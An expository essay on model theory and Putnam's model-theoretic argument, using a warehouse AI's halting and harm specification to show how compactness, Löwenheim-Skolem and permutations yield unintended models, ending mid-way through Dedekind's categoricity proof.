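# Can a formal specification fix its own meaning? Categoricity, second-order logic and the "just more theory" objection

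## Formal specifications and the models they do not exclude

A formal specification is a set of sentences in a formal language that a system, or the system's effects, must satisfy. Engineers write one to state what a program should do, in terms exact enough that software can search the sentences for contradictions, draw consequences from them, or prove that a given piece of code satisfies them. In the late 1940s Alan Turing observed that annotating a program with facts about its state at chosen points made it easier to reason about. By the end of the 1960s Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur had developed axiomatic methods for proving that a program agrees with such annotations, according to *Formal Specification*, van Lamsweerde's 2000 survey of the field.

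Some researchers want to do the same for AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks safety specifications on a scale. At level 0 there is no specification, at level 3 people write formal sentences by hand about a few tractable properties, and at level 7 the specification encodes everything humans might want in every context. The scale measures how much the sentences cover, which is separate from what they are about. A formal sentence is a string of symbols, and the same string can be true under readings its writer never intended. Logicians and philosophers of mathematics have argued for about a century over whether anything can rule such readings out, mostly using the natural numbers as their example. The argument applies equally to a specification given to a machine.

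### Symbols, models and truth

A formal language has two kinds of symbol. Logical symbols such as "not", "and", "for all" and "=" keep the same meaning in every interpretation. The others, which are names such as 0, predicate symbols such as Human, and function symbols such as S (for "the next step after"), can be interpreted in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory* sets out the standard way to describe an interpretation, starting with a set of objects, usually non-empty, called the domain. Each name gets one object from the domain. Each predicate symbol gets a set of objects, or a set of pairs if it expresses a relation such as "earlier than". Each function symbol gets a function from the domain to itself. Logicians call the domain together with these assignments a structure.

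Truth in a structure is defined first for simple sentences and then for the larger ones built from them, an approach that goes back to Alfred Tarski. "Human(a)" is true when the object named by "a" belongs to the set assigned to "Human". "Not A" is true when A is not true, "A and B" is true when both parts are, and "for all x, A(x)" is true when A holds of every object in the domain. A set of sentences is a theory, and a structure in which all of them are true is a model of that theory. A specification is therefore a theory. Its intended model is the one its writer had in mind, and any other model is a deviant model.

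Two structures are isomorphic when their domains match one to one in a way that preserves every named object, relation and function. If Ann is taller than Ben in one structure, whatever matches Ann stands in the corresponding relation to whatever matches Ben in the other. Isomorphic structures make the same sentences true, because a sentence's truth in a structure depends only on the pattern in which the symbols apply to objects, not on which objects they are.

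The languages themselves differ in strength. A first-order language can generalise only about the objects in the domain, as in "Every step comes before the next one". A second-order language can also generalise about sets of those objects and relations between them, as in "Every non-empty set of steps has an earliest member". No first-order sentence expresses this second example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* explains. The difference also appears in ordinary English. George Boolos's example was "There are some critics who admire only each other", which asserts that a certain group of critics exists without picking out any critic in it.

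### A specification with two clauses

Consider an AI system that runs a warehouse. It works in discrete steps, and its operators can send it a stop command. Its specification has a halting clause and a harm clause:

$$\forall t\,(\mathrm{Stop}(t) \rightarrow \exists u\,(t < u \wedge \mathrm{Halt}(u)))$$

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Human}(x) \rightarrow \neg \mathrm{Harmed}(x))$$

In words: every stop command is followed at some later step by a halt, and no human is harmed. ("Harmed" here means harmed at any point in the run.)

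The warehouse specification is small but fairly representative, because it contains one clause of each of the two kinds, liveness and safety, from which engineers can build any requirement on a system's possible histories. The halting clause has the form that *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal $\mu$-Calculus Formulae* (2024) calls "response", where one kind of action must come after another. It is a liveness property, which means roughly that something good eventually happens. The harm clause is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) illustrates both with a lift, which must never arrive at a floor without a call (safety) and must eventually arrive wherever someone has called it (liveness). The same work reports that any property that amounts to a set of possible histories of a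 system is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

### Reading "human" as "crate"

Suppose the warehouse holds three people, Ann, Ben and Cem, and three crates. "Harmed" covers broken things as well as injured people. The writer of the harm clause pictured a run in which all three people stay safe, and did not mind if a crate broke. Say that crate 1 breaks in that run. In the actual run, the system injures Ann and leaves all three crates intact.

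| | Human | Harmed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run the writer pictured | Ann, Ben, Cem | crate 1 | nobody |
| The actual run, ordinary reading | Ann, Ben, Cem | Ann | Ann |
| The actual run, "human" read as "crate" | crates 1, 2, 3 | Ann | nothing |

Ann is hurt in the actual run, so the harm clause is false on the ordinary reading, but it is true of the same run if "human" is read as "crate".

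The crate reading has exactly the structure the writer pictured. Matching Ann with crate 1, Ben with crate 2 and Cem with crate 3 turns the top row of the table into the bottom row. In both rows, three things count as Human, and one of the remaining three counts as Harmed. The crate reading is a relabelled model, a deviant model with the same structure as the intended one but with the words standing for different things. A longer specification would not exclude it. If the writer adds a predicate "Crate", that word can stand for the three people and the match still holds. Any further word can be reinterpreted using the same match, so every sentence that was true in the pictured run stays true.

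The crates are only one example. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six objects "Human" stands for. Ten of those choices leave Ann out, and the harm clause is true on all ten.

Button and Walsh (2016), in *Structure and Categoricity*, call the general recipe the Push-Through Construction. It starts with any structure and any one-to-one matching π between its domain and another set of objects, or between the domain and itself in a different order. Each name now stands for π of whatever it stood for before, and the predicates and function symbols are reinterpreted to match. The result is always isomorphic to the original. Button and Walsh describe this as trivial, which it is, and the triviality makes it hard to escape, because the construction works for both finite and infinite domains and needs no theorem about the logic. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, whose own example exchanged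 cats for cherries, used it to ask what could fix the reference of any word.

### A halt that comes after every finite step

The halting clause has deviant models of another kind, in which the structure itself is different. The tool for finding them is the compactness theorem, which Anatolii Mal'tsev first stated for first-order languages in general in 1938:

*If every finite subset of a first-order theory has a model, then the whole theory has a model.*

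The reason is that proofs are finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* states Kurt Gödel's 1930 completeness theorem as the claim that a set of first-order sentences has a model whenever no contradiction can be derived from it. So if an infinite set had no model, a contradiction could be derived from it. That derivation would use only finitely many of the sentences, and those sentences would have no model either.

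Let T be the two clauses of the warehouse specification plus any first-order axioms about steps that the writer likes, such as that steps come in a single line with 0 first, that S(t) comes immediately after t, and that every step except 0 has one just before it. T may even contain every first-order truth about the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition and multiplication. The argument needs only that T sets no deadline for halting, meaning that for each ordinary number n, T has a model in which the steps are the ordinary numbers, a stop command arrives at step 0, and the machine has not halted by step n. The halting clause as written sets no deadline, since "at some later step" allows any later step.

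Add to T the following sentences, without end:

$$\mathrm{Stop}(0),\ \neg \mathrm{Halt}(0),\ \neg \mathrm{Halt}(S0),\ \neg \mathrm{Halt}(SS0),\ \ldots$$

Any finite subset of this enlarged theory involves only finitely many steps. Let k be the last of them. A model of T in which the machine first halts after step k satisfies the subset. So every finite subset has a model, and by compactness the enlarged theory has one too.

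In that model, there is a stop command at step 0, and the halting clause is true, so the machine halts at some later step u. But u is not 0, 1, 2 or any other step that someone could reach by counting, because the added sentences exclude each of these. Since the steps form a single line, u must come after all of them, and counting backwards from u (u−1, u−2, u−3) never reaches 0. If T includes the sentence "if there is a halt, there is a first halt", then some such u is the first, and the machine is running at u−1 and has halted at u. Someone who watched the machine through every finite step after the stop command would never see it halt, even though the halting clause is true.

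This is a nonstandard model, one whose structure differs from that of the intended model. In it, the machine can run through all the finite steps without halting and the halting clause is still true. In the intended model, an infinite run without a halt makes the clause false. This problem is easy to confuse with a more familiar one about liveness, which is that no finite test can refute the halting clause, since any finite run without a halt might continue to one. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal $\mu$-Calculus Formulae* makes this point about liveness properties in general.

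Such models are useful in mathematics. Abraham Robinson used compactness to build a structure that agrees with the real numbers on every first-order sentence but also contains infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than 0 but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* explains that this let him reconstruct Leibniz's arguments about infinitesimals and apply their conclusions to the ordinary reals.

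Computer scientists have also encountered late halts, and Andréka, Németi and Sain deliberately allowed them in *A Complete Logic for Reasoning about Programs via Nonstandard Model Theory I*. Their models of a running program include a separate structure of time points, which need only satisfy the first-order axioms about time that the user chooses. When a program "terminates at time b", b can be any point in that structure, standard or not. This gave them a logic of programs that is compact and has a complete, mechanically checkable notion of proof, which they had found to be impossible with standard time.

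Engineers use Hoare logic to prove that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds when it ends. In *Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics*, Cousot (2026) proved that the same statements are valid in Hoare logic whether executions are confined to ordinary steps or may also extend through nonstandard ones. One of the paper's examples is a program that sets y to 0 and then adds 1 to x for as long as y equals 0. At every ordinary step y is 0 and the loop continues, but at the nonstandard steps y can be any positive constant.

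These models can prevent verification tools from proving true theorems about programs. *Complete first-order reasoning for functional programs* (Murali, Peña and colleagues, 2026) studies the method used by tools such as Liquid Haskell and Leon, which is to unfold the definitions of functions and reason about the result. The method proves exactly those theorems that hold in every model of the axioms. It cannot prove, for example, that a program that searches a sorted list for a number returns "yes" exactly when the number is in the list. This is true of all finite lists, but the axioms also have a model containing an endless list of zeros whose set of elements is {0, −1}. The definition permits the stray −1 because it requires only that the elements of a list be its first item together with the elements of the remainder, and the remainder of this list also has the stray −1. When the program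 searches this list for −1, it finds only zeros and returns "no". No real program ever encounters such a list, but the engineer has to supply an extra lemma that excludes it before the tool can prove the theorem.

### The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem

Compactness shows that this or that theory has a nonstandard model. A second theorem covers every first-order theory with an infinite model. Two infinite sets have the same size when their members match one to one, and Georg Cantor showed that infinite sets come in different sizes: there are more real numbers than natural numbers. Sets no larger than the natural numbers are countable. The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, in the form that Button and Walsh give, is this:

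*If a countable first-order theory has any infinite model, then for each infinite size there is a model of the theory with exactly that size.*

The downward half of the theorem guarantees that a large model contains a smaller one, and the upward half guarantees that a model can be extended to an arbitrarily large one. Both halves guarantee that exactly the same first-order sentences are true in the new model as in the old one.

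Isomorphic structures have the same size, so a countable first-order theory with an infinite model always has models that are not isomorphic to each other. Logicians say that such a theory is not categorical. Any specification anyone could write down is countable, and any specification with an unending series of steps has an infinite domain in its intended model. So no first-order specification of that kind determines even the structure of what it describes, let alone the objects in it. A theory meant to describe the real numbers, perhaps for speeds and distances, has a countable model that lacks most of the reals. A theory of steps has a model with more steps than there are natural numbers. Size alone cannot identify the intended model, because the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem also gives a countable version of the late-halt model, which is the same size as the natural numbers.

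A first-order sentence can exclude every nonstandard model of a finite domain. For the warehouse, it can say that there are exactly six things, that exactly three are Human, that exactly one is Harmed, and that the Harmed one is not Human. All models of that sentence are isomorphic, so none is nonstandard. But the sentence still allows the crate reading, as well as readings in which "human" stands for three planets or three prime numbers. A remedy for nonstandard models may therefore do nothing about relabelled ones. Logicians often call any unintended model "nonstandard", which obscures the difference.

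Compactness and the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem both fail for second-order logic if "every set" ranges over all subsets of the domain. The steps that come after every finite step form a non-empty set with no earliest member. A second-order sentence stating that every non-empty set of steps has an earliest member would therefore exclude the late halt, provided that its quantifier ranges over this set.

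### Ordinary drafting errors

Deviant models are different from the mistakes people usually worry about in specifications. Suppose the warehouse system takes a thousand steps a second and halts a trillion steps after the stop command, which is a little over thirty years. The halting clause is true in the intended model, where every word means what the writer meant by it, but the writer wrote "eventually" when they wanted the system to halt soon. Similarly, if "harmed" covers only physical injury, locking the staff in overnight does not count as harming them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls such cases specification failure, in which the criterion leaves out consequences that become important once the system acts. It adds that an omission alone does not make a specification unsafe, since that depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the system.

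A writer fixes a drafting error by working out what was missing and adding it. A deadline of ten steps would fix the thirty-year delay. It would also rule out the late-halt model, since the compactness argument works only for a theory without a deadline. It would not rule out the crate reading, where the writer has nothing missing to work out because the harm clause was already right on its intended reading.

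Engineers have a working answer to this, and it lies outside the formal sentences. Van Lamsweerde says that a good specification is, among other things, unambiguous, meaning that it does not have "multiple interpretations of interest" that make it true. Without the words "of interest", every specification would fail this test because of the Push-Through Construction. He adds in the same survey that a formal specification is meaningless without a precise but informal explanation of which things in the world its symbols stand for. The explanation has to be informal because a formal one would contain symbols that also needed explaining. For people who speak the same language and work in the same warehouse, a note that "Human" means human is normally enough. A machine that receives only the sentences does not have the note, and translating the note into the formal language and appending it only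 gives the machine more sentences. This leaves open whether anything added to the sentences can remove the deviant models.

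## Putnam's case that added constraints never fix an interpretation

Hilary Putnam argued that adding more sentences or observations to a theory can never remove its deviant models. He first made the case in *Realism and Reason* (1977), then extended it in *Models and Reality* (1980) and *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). His examples came from set theory and empirical science, but the argument applies to any theory, including a specification.

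### The moderate realist

In *Models and Reality* Putnam describes three positions on reference and truth. Platonists hold that the mind grasps concepts or mathematical objects directly, through a special power that they don't try to explain further. Verificationists explain understanding in terms of proof and evidence, so understanding "there are more real numbers than natural numbers" means knowing what would count as proving it. Moderate realists want to do without special powers but also hold that a sentence is true when the things its words stand for are as the sentence describes them, whether or not anyone could find out.

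Putnam's target is the moderate realist. The writer of the harm clause would naturally hold this position, since he or she takes "Human" to stand for people and would not claim that any occult faculty connects the word to them. The moderate realist has to explain what makes one model the intended one, and Putnam considers two kinds of constraint that might explain this. Theoretical constraints are sentences that the intended model must make true. Operational constraints require the model to agree with what people observe and measure.

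### More sentences, then more measurements

Putnam begins with ZF, the standard Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms for sets. Cantor's result that the real numbers are uncountable is a theorem of ZF. Yet by the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, if ZF has a model, it has a countable one. The object in that model that satisfies the definition of "the set of all real numbers" has only countably many members.

Thoralf Skolem explained in 1922 why this is not a contradiction. A set is uncountable if there is no one-to-one matching between it and the natural numbers, and in a given model "there is" covers only the objects of that model. The matching exists outside the model. Most logicians regard this as a curiosity about formal systems. Putnam thought it was a serious problem for the philosophy of language, because the same reasoning applies to a formalised version of all of science, or of everything anyone believes.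 If the axioms don't capture the intended notion of a set, it is hard to see which further sentences would.

Measurements do not fix an interpretation either. Suppose that scientists could measure countably many physical magnitudes, each to any rational accuracy, at every point in space and time with rational coordinates. This is far more data than anyone will ever have, but it is still countable. The downward Löwenheim-Skolem theorem therefore gives a countable model, contained in the original one, that preserves all these values.

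A mathematician might not care which model is intended if all the models make the same sentences true, but Putnam argues that the axioms will always leave some sentences open. Axioms have to come from human decisions or experience, and no mechanical procedure could list a complete set of axioms for set theory, so it is hard to imagine people ever arriving at one. An open sentence is true in some models of the axioms and false in others. If nothing singles out one of these models, the sentence has no settled truth value.

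### A model that agrees with every measurement

Putnam's example of an open sentence is "V = L", which Kurt Gödel proposed as an axiom in 1938. V is the universe of all sets. L contains only the constructible sets, which can be pictured as being built in stages. The construction starts with nothing, and each new stage adds exactly the sets that a formula can define in terms of the earlier stages. The stages are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, then continue through the infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite. If V = L is true, every set appears at some stage. Gödel used L to prove that adding the axiom of choice and the generalised continuum hypothesis to ZF cannot introduce a contradiction. He later came to believe that V = L is false, an intuition that Putnam says many set theorists share.

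Putnam then proves a theorem about ω-models, which are models whose natural numbers are the standard ones, with nothing after 0, 1, 2 and so on:

*ZF plus V = L has an ω-model that contains any given countable set of real numbers.*

The proof starts by reducing the problem to one about single real numbers. One real can store countably many others, for instance by interleaving their digits, so it is enough to find a model that contains one given real s. A real can also store a whole countable model: number the objects of the model and record, for each pair, whether the first is a member of the second. The theorem then has the form

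$$\forall s\,\exists M\,A(M,s)$$

where s and M range over real numbers, and A(M, s) expresses that M codes an ω-model of ZF plus V = L in which s appears. Apart from s and M, the formula A involves only natural numbers.

Now let s and M range over constructible reals only. L contains every constructible s, its natural numbers are standard, and both ZF and V = L are true in it. For any such s, a version of the downward Löwenheim-Skolem theorem reduces L to a countable model that still contains s, and Gödel's work shows that this model and the real that codes it are constructible. So the sentence is true in L. Joseph Shoenfield had proved that any sentence of this form that is true in L is also true in V. The sentence therefore holds for every real s, including any that are not constructible.

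This proof needs an assumption beyond ZF. The theorem implies that ZF has a model, which ZF cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Putnam relies on the extra assumption when he uses the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem to get a smaller model from L, which is too large to be a set. Many set theorists would accept an assumption strong enough for the proof.

The theorem is surprising if Gödel was right and some real number s is not constructible. Some ω-model still contains s and satisfies "s is constructible". This is possible because the model's stages are indexed by nonstandard ordinals, even though its natural numbers are standard. Genuine ordinals are well-ordered, meaning that any non-empty set of them has a first member. Some non-empty collections of the model's "ordinals" have no first member, but no such collection is a set in the model. The late-halt model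 had the same defect, but in the numbers that count its steps.

To apply the theorem, Putnam takes a countable set of magnitudes that includes everything sentient beings could measure. A countable set of real numbers codes the correct value of each magnitude at every point with rational coordinates. Suppose someone formalises all of science within ZF plus V = L. By the theorem, the resulting theory has a model in which every measurable magnitude has its correct value and every set is constructible. Gödel would have to say that this is not the intended model. Putnam asks why not, since it satisfies every theoretical and operational constraint.

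Gödel could propose "V ≠ L" as a further axiom, which would exclude the model. Putnam thinks that someone who believes mathematicians settle such questions by choosing axioms can do this, but a realist can't, because for a realist V = L was already true or false before anyone chose. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, observes that the argument about V = L is the only part of Putnam's case that needs advanced model theory, and that its result bears only on a kind of Platonism about mathematics. The rest of the case depends on much simpler results.

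### Measurements that nobody makes

Putnam argues that there are only countably many measurements, and he considers an objection. Imagine a detector that reports, once a minute, whether there is a particle within a small volume around its centre. Even if it runs forever, it makes only countably many reports. But it could have been r centimetres to the left, and then its reports would have been different. There is one such possibility for each real number r, so there are uncountably many facts about what the detector would have reported.

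The first of Putnam's two replies is that nobody could know r exactly. People could know only facts of the form "if someone did A, within such-and-such a tolerance, the result would fall in this range with a probability between a and b". If the tolerances, ranges and probabilities are all fractions, there are only countably many such facts, and a model can satisfy all of them. This reply is not very strong against a realist, whose claim was about what the facts are rather than what anyone could know.

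Putnam's second reply is that the realist can't use facts about what would have happened without the word "would", or an equivalent predicate such as "subjunctively necessitates". That predicate needs an interpretation like any other. A model that fits the theory and the actual observations also interprets this predicate, in a way that makes the right conditional sentences true. So the appeal to possible measurements rules out no such models unless something has already fixed the meaning of "would". Putnam replies to causal theories of reference in the same way.

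### The ideal theory cannot be false

*Realism and Reason* gives a simpler argument that does not involve set theory. Its target is the view Putnam calls metaphysical realism. The most important consequence of this view is that even an ideal theory might be false. An ideal theory predicts every observation correctly and is as simple, elegant and plausible as anyone could wish. For example, we might all be brains in vats, and our ideal theory might describe a world that doesn't exist.

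Putnam argues that a metaphysical realist cannot make sense of the claim that an ideal theory could be false. Let T be an ideal theory that correctly implies that the world contains infinitely many things. T is consistent, so it has a model, and by the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem it has a model with exactly as many objects as the world. Putnam matches these objects one to one with the things in the world, and lets each predicate of T apply to the things whose matching objects it applies to in the model. Under this correspondence between words and things, which he calls SAT, every sentence of T is true of the world. The realist will say that SAT is not the intended correspondence. But SAT satisfies the theoretical constraints because it makes T true, and the operational constraints because T agrees with every observation.

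In *Models and Reality* Putnam answers the objection that SAT could conflict with the observations by matching the word "red" with things that aren't red. He fixes the meaning of observational words such as "red", "hard" and "touches" for everything people can observe with their senses. The ideal theory has a name for each observable thing and implies all the correct observational sentences about it. Putnam then takes any model of the theory and replaces the objects that stand in for observable things with the things themselves. In the resulting model, "red" is true of exactly those observable things that are red, while "electron" can stand for anything that makes the theory true.

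In this version of the argument, words like "cat" and "table" keep a fixed interpretation, and only theoretical words like "electron" lose theirs. Putnam then extends the argument. If the operational constraint is that a theory should correctly predict people's sensations, then "cat" and "dog" are theoretical words too, and their interpretations also vary from model to model. He argues the same about words for one's past sensations, and remarks in passing that if the brain works like a computer, the interpretation of its inner language would not be fixed either. Which words the argument affects depends on what the operational constraints cover.

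The mathematician Max Newman made the central point in 1928, and Button names him as a forerunner of both this argument and the permutation argument below. Newman was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. On that view, a scientist knows only that some relation among unperceived things has a certain structure. Newman objected that this knowledge is nearly empty, because if there are enough things, one can always find a relation with the required structure by pairing them off suitably. The only substantial information left in the theory is how many things there are. Putnam turned this objection about scientific knowledge into one about what words can mean.

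### Cats and cherries

Putnam's argument from the ideal theory shows that such a theory always has some interpretation that makes it true. His permutation argument in *Reason, Truth and History* shows that if there is one such interpretation, there are many.

Putnam starts with the sentence "A cat is on a mat" and defines two new words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", that stand for different things depending on the facts. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, summarise the cases. If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" stands for cherries and "mat\*" for trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words stand for cats and mats. In all remaining cases no cat is on a mat, and Putnam uses quarks to ensure that no cat\* is on a mat\*. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is therefore true in exactly the possible situations in which "A cat is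 on a mat" is true. In the actual world, where some cats are on mats and some cherries are on trees, the starred sentence is about cherries.

Putnam extends this to a whole language with the construction that Button and Walsh call Push-Through, here applied by rearranging the objects of a single domain. In an example adapted from Button, Ajax and Betty are cats and Chad is a cherry. Under a new interpretation, "Ajax" names Betty, "Betty" names Chad, "Chad" names Ajax, and "cat" applies to Betty and Chad, even though Chad is a cherry. "Ajax is a cat", "Betty is a cat" and "Chad is not a cat" are true under both the old interpretation and the new one.

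In general, let W be the intended model and π a permutation, which moves the objects of the domain around without merging any two or leaving any out. The permuted model P interprets each name c and each predicate R as follows:

$$c^{P} = \pi(c^{W}), \qquad R^{P} = \{(\pi(a_1),\ldots,\pi(a_n)) : (a_1,\ldots,a_n) \in R^{W}\}$$

A simple sentence Rc is true in P when π(c^W) belongs to R^P. Since π never sends two objects to the same object, this happens exactly when c^W belongs to R^W, which is when Rc is true in W. "Not" and "and" preserve this agreement because they depend only on the truth values of their parts. "For all x" preserves it too, because π reaches every object, so the objects π(a) make up the whole domain. So every sentence, however long, has the same truth value in P as in W.

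The cat\* example goes further than the crate reading of the warehouse, which matched the facts of a single run. Putnam's method can use a different permutation for each possible world, so that every sentence keeps its truth value in all of them. A writer could therefore specify whether each sentence would be true in each conceivable situation and still not determine what any word stands for. Abbott and Hauser point out that this is no objection to model theory as a way of describing meaning. Model theory is meant to work out which sentences are true given an assignment of things to words, not to explain where that assignment comes from.

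### "Just more theory"

The obvious explanation for why "cat" refers to cats and not cherries is that cats cause people to say "cat" and cherries mostly don't. Putnam and Saul Kripke had helped to create the causal theory of reference. Their versions described how a community passes on a word's reference, and Putnam says they did not try to explain how a word first gets one. Other philosophers had since proposed that causal chains do explain this, at least for some basic words. In one version, a word refers to the main source of the beliefs people express with it.

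In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam answers that how "causes" can refer uniquely is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" can. The answer gets its name from *Models and Reality*, where he writes that adding a causal theory of reference to the formalised language of science "is just adding more theory". The earlier arguments already allowed for a theory of any size, even one that consists of all true sentences.

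Suppose that someone adds the sentence "'Cat' refers to the things that cause people to say 'cat'" to the example of the shuffled cats. The permutation moves only Ajax, Betty and Chad, and leaves people and their words where they are. It also reinterprets "causes", which now relates Chad to someone's saying "cat" wherever it used to relate Betty. On this reading it is true that Chad "causes" people to say "cat", and so that "cat" "refers" to Chad. The added sentence is therefore true, along with all the others. It would exclude the shuffled reading only if "causes" already stood for causation. Putnam says that the word would have to be attached to that relation with "metaphysical glue".

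Putnam accepts that causal theories of reference may be good science, and that an account of how brains represent their surroundings probably needs something like them. But he claims that no such theory, however accurate, can explain how the whole body of theory that contains it gets its reference. The best-known reply is that the causal theorist requires causation itself, rather than a sentence about causation, to connect words with things. Lewis (1984) develops this reply in *Putnam's Paradox* by arguing that the world limits what words can refer to.

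Putnam applies the same argument to second-order logic in a single sentence. The second-order axiom about earliest members excludes the late halt only under full semantics, where "every set" ranges over all subsets of the domain. Under Henkin semantics, "every set" ranges over a chosen collection of subsets that satisfies the axioms of second-order logic. If the collection leaves out the set of steps that come after every finite step, the axiom is true and the late halt is possible again. People who use the formalism write the same axioms and accept the same proofs on either reading. Putnam concludes that their use of it does not determine that they mean all subsets, and that the realist has to credit the mind with a special power to grasp second-order notions.

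Button (2018), in *Mathematical internal realism*, expands this into a regress. If someone explains what numbers are by presenting a theory and insists that we read it with full semantics, we have to understand "all subsets", a mathematical notion that no one is born with. A second theory that explains this notion would also have unintended readings, and we would need a third theory to exclude them. Nobody could learn a mathematical concept if learning each theory required already understanding the next.

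### Use, theory and nothing else

These theorems show that certain constraints leave more than one model, but none of them by itself shows that reference is indeterminate. To conclude that nothing fixes the intended model, Putnam also needs the premise that nothing besides these constraints could fix it. He introduces this premise by asking what our understanding of a language could be, for a naturalistically minded philosopher, beyond the way we use it. He counts as use the sentences people accept and the observations and measurements they require those sentences to fit.

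The whole case depends on this premise, which is not a mathematical result. Platonists deny it. Putnam answers them by asking what neural process could count as perceiving a mathematical object, and why it would be a perception of that object rather than another. This is a fair challenge to Platonism, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that using a word includes more than Putnam's two items. People feed cats, trip over them and take them to the vet. If all of this is part of how they use "cat", then use already distinguishes cats from cherries, and the permutation argument works only if the "just more theory" reply can replace these dealings with sentences about them. The premise is much harder to resist for sets, since people have no physical dealings with them.

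Putnam himself did not conclude that "cat" fails to refer to cats. He thought that conclusion absurd and used the argument as a *reductio* of metaphysical realism, which he believed led to it. Button stresses this because readers so often take Putnam for a sceptic about meaning. (Some critics also charge that the argument undermines itself, since Putnam has to mean something definite in order to state it.)

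### Understanding as the ability to verify

Putnam's own solution is to reject the question of which interpretation a language has once its complete use has been described. He thinks philosophers who ask it mistakenly treat the interpretation as something additional to the use. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can," he writes.

The alternative comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who took it from intuitionism, a school of mathematics that identifies truth with the possibility of a proof. On this account, understanding a mathematical sentence means being able to recognise a proof of it, and understanding "There is a cow in front of me" means knowing what would verify it. This kind of understanding doesn't involve models, so there is no need to pick one out. Putnam keeps the parts of ordinary mathematics that intuitionists give up. He admits that, unlike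 proof, verification in science comes in degrees, can be overturned by later evidence, and usually applies to whole theories rather than single sentences.

Someone who understands a language in this way can then use it to talk about reference and models. "'Cow' refers to cows" follows from the definition of "refers". A model that swaps cats and dogs is unintended because we don't intend "cat" to refer to dogs. According to Putnam, the metaphysical realist can't give this answer, because its words would themselves need an interpretation. He adds that the verificationist account has to apply at every level, including the language used to describe verification. If understanding at some level consists in knowing which things the words stand for, the argument starts again there.

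A causal theorist may object that Putnam applies a double standard. He does not treat the ability to verify as one more theory in need of interpretation, because verifying is something people do rather than something they assert. But causation is also something that happens rather than something people assert, and he does not exempt it. Putnam would reply that the causal theorist still has to explain how words come to stand for one set of things in an independent world, while the verificationist has given up trying to explain this. That difference is real, but it means the verificationist avoids the problem by trying to explain less.

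The solution requires Putnam to give up views he had held as a metaphysical realist. He concedes in *Realism and Reason* that on this point the verificationists "were right and we were wrong", and he can no longer hold that an ideal theory could be false. He also has to accept what he calls soft facts, whose truth depends partly on the speaker's interests and decisions, and he suggests that V = L may be one. In another of his examples, extraterrestrials with advanced mathematics reject the axiom of choice, perhaps because it implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into a ball of a different size. Putnam would not say that they had made a mistake, because the axiom is true in the sense our theory gives it but false in the sense theirs does.

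The solution also gives a writer nothing to add to a specification. It explains why the crate reading is unintended for people who can already tell a human from a crate, but that ability is not a sentence the writer could include.

Putnam later gave up this position. In *Reason, Truth and History* he equated truth with an idealised form of rational acceptability, but he endorsed that definition only for a time, according to *Experience*, a book chapter on this part of his thought. Philosophers usually call his view from these years internal realism. Button notes that Putnam never developed its mathematical side beyond the sketch in *Models and Reality*, and that he eventually abandoned internal realism. By 1994 he was defending what he called natural realism, the view that people perceive cats and tables directly rather than through intervening sensations. If people perceive cats directly,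 a naturalistic philosopher has more to work with than accepted sentences and predicted sensations, so the original argument can no longer rely on the premise that these are all there is.

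## The case that second-order logic fixes the natural numbers

Putnam dealt with second-order logic in a single sentence, but his opponents can cite a theorem that Richard Dedekind published in 1888 in *Was sind und was sollen die Zahlen?* ("What are numbers and what should they be?"). In modern terms, the theorem shows that second-order Peano arithmetic is categorical, meaning that all its full models are isomorphic. If "every set" ranges over all subsets of the domain, a few short axioms exclude every nonstandard number.

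### The axioms

Lowercase letters range over the objects in the domain, the capital X ranges over sets of those objects, and X(x) means that x belongs to X. The symbol 0 names one object, and S(x) is the next object after x.

$$\forall x\; S(x) \neq 0$$

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,(S(x) = S(y) \rightarrow x = y)$$

$$\forall X\,\big[\big(X(0) \wedge \forall x\,(X(x) \rightarrow X(S(x)))\big) \rightarrow \forall x\,X(x)\big]$$

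In words, 0 does not come next after any number, and no two numbers have the same next number. The third axiom, induction, is that any set containing 0 and the next number after each of its members contains every number.

The first two axioms prevent the numbers from looping. The twelve hours on a clock, where 0 follows 11, satisfy the second and third axioms but not the first. A sequence that runs 0, 1, 2 and then returns to 1 satisfies the first and third but not the second, because 1 follows both 0 and 2. The third axiom, induction, rules out anything that can't be reached from 0 by repeatedly moving to the next number.

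Four more axioms govern addition and multiplication:

$$x + 0 = x, \quad x + S(y) = S(x + y), \quad x \cdot 0 = 0, \quad x \cdot S(y) = (x \cdot y) + x$$

Joyce (2005) explains in *Notes on Richard Dedekind's Was sind und was sollen die Zahlen?* that Dedekind did not need axioms for addition and multiplication. Dedekind, who began with 1 rather than 0, proved that a rule which gives a first value, and a way to get each later value from the one before, always determines exactly one function. He then used such rules to define addition and multiplication.

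### Dedekind's proof

Take any two full models, M and K. The obvious way to match them is to send the 0 of M to the 0 of K, and then to keep moving one place along in both:

$$f(0_M) = 0_K, \qquad f(S_M(x)) = S_K(f(x))$$

But the two instructions don't guarantee that a function satisfying them exists. If M were the clock and K the ordinary numbers, twelve steps would lead back to 0 in M but to 12 in K, so f(0) would have to be both 0 and 12. The proof therefore has to show that no such conflict arises when both structures satisfy the axioms.

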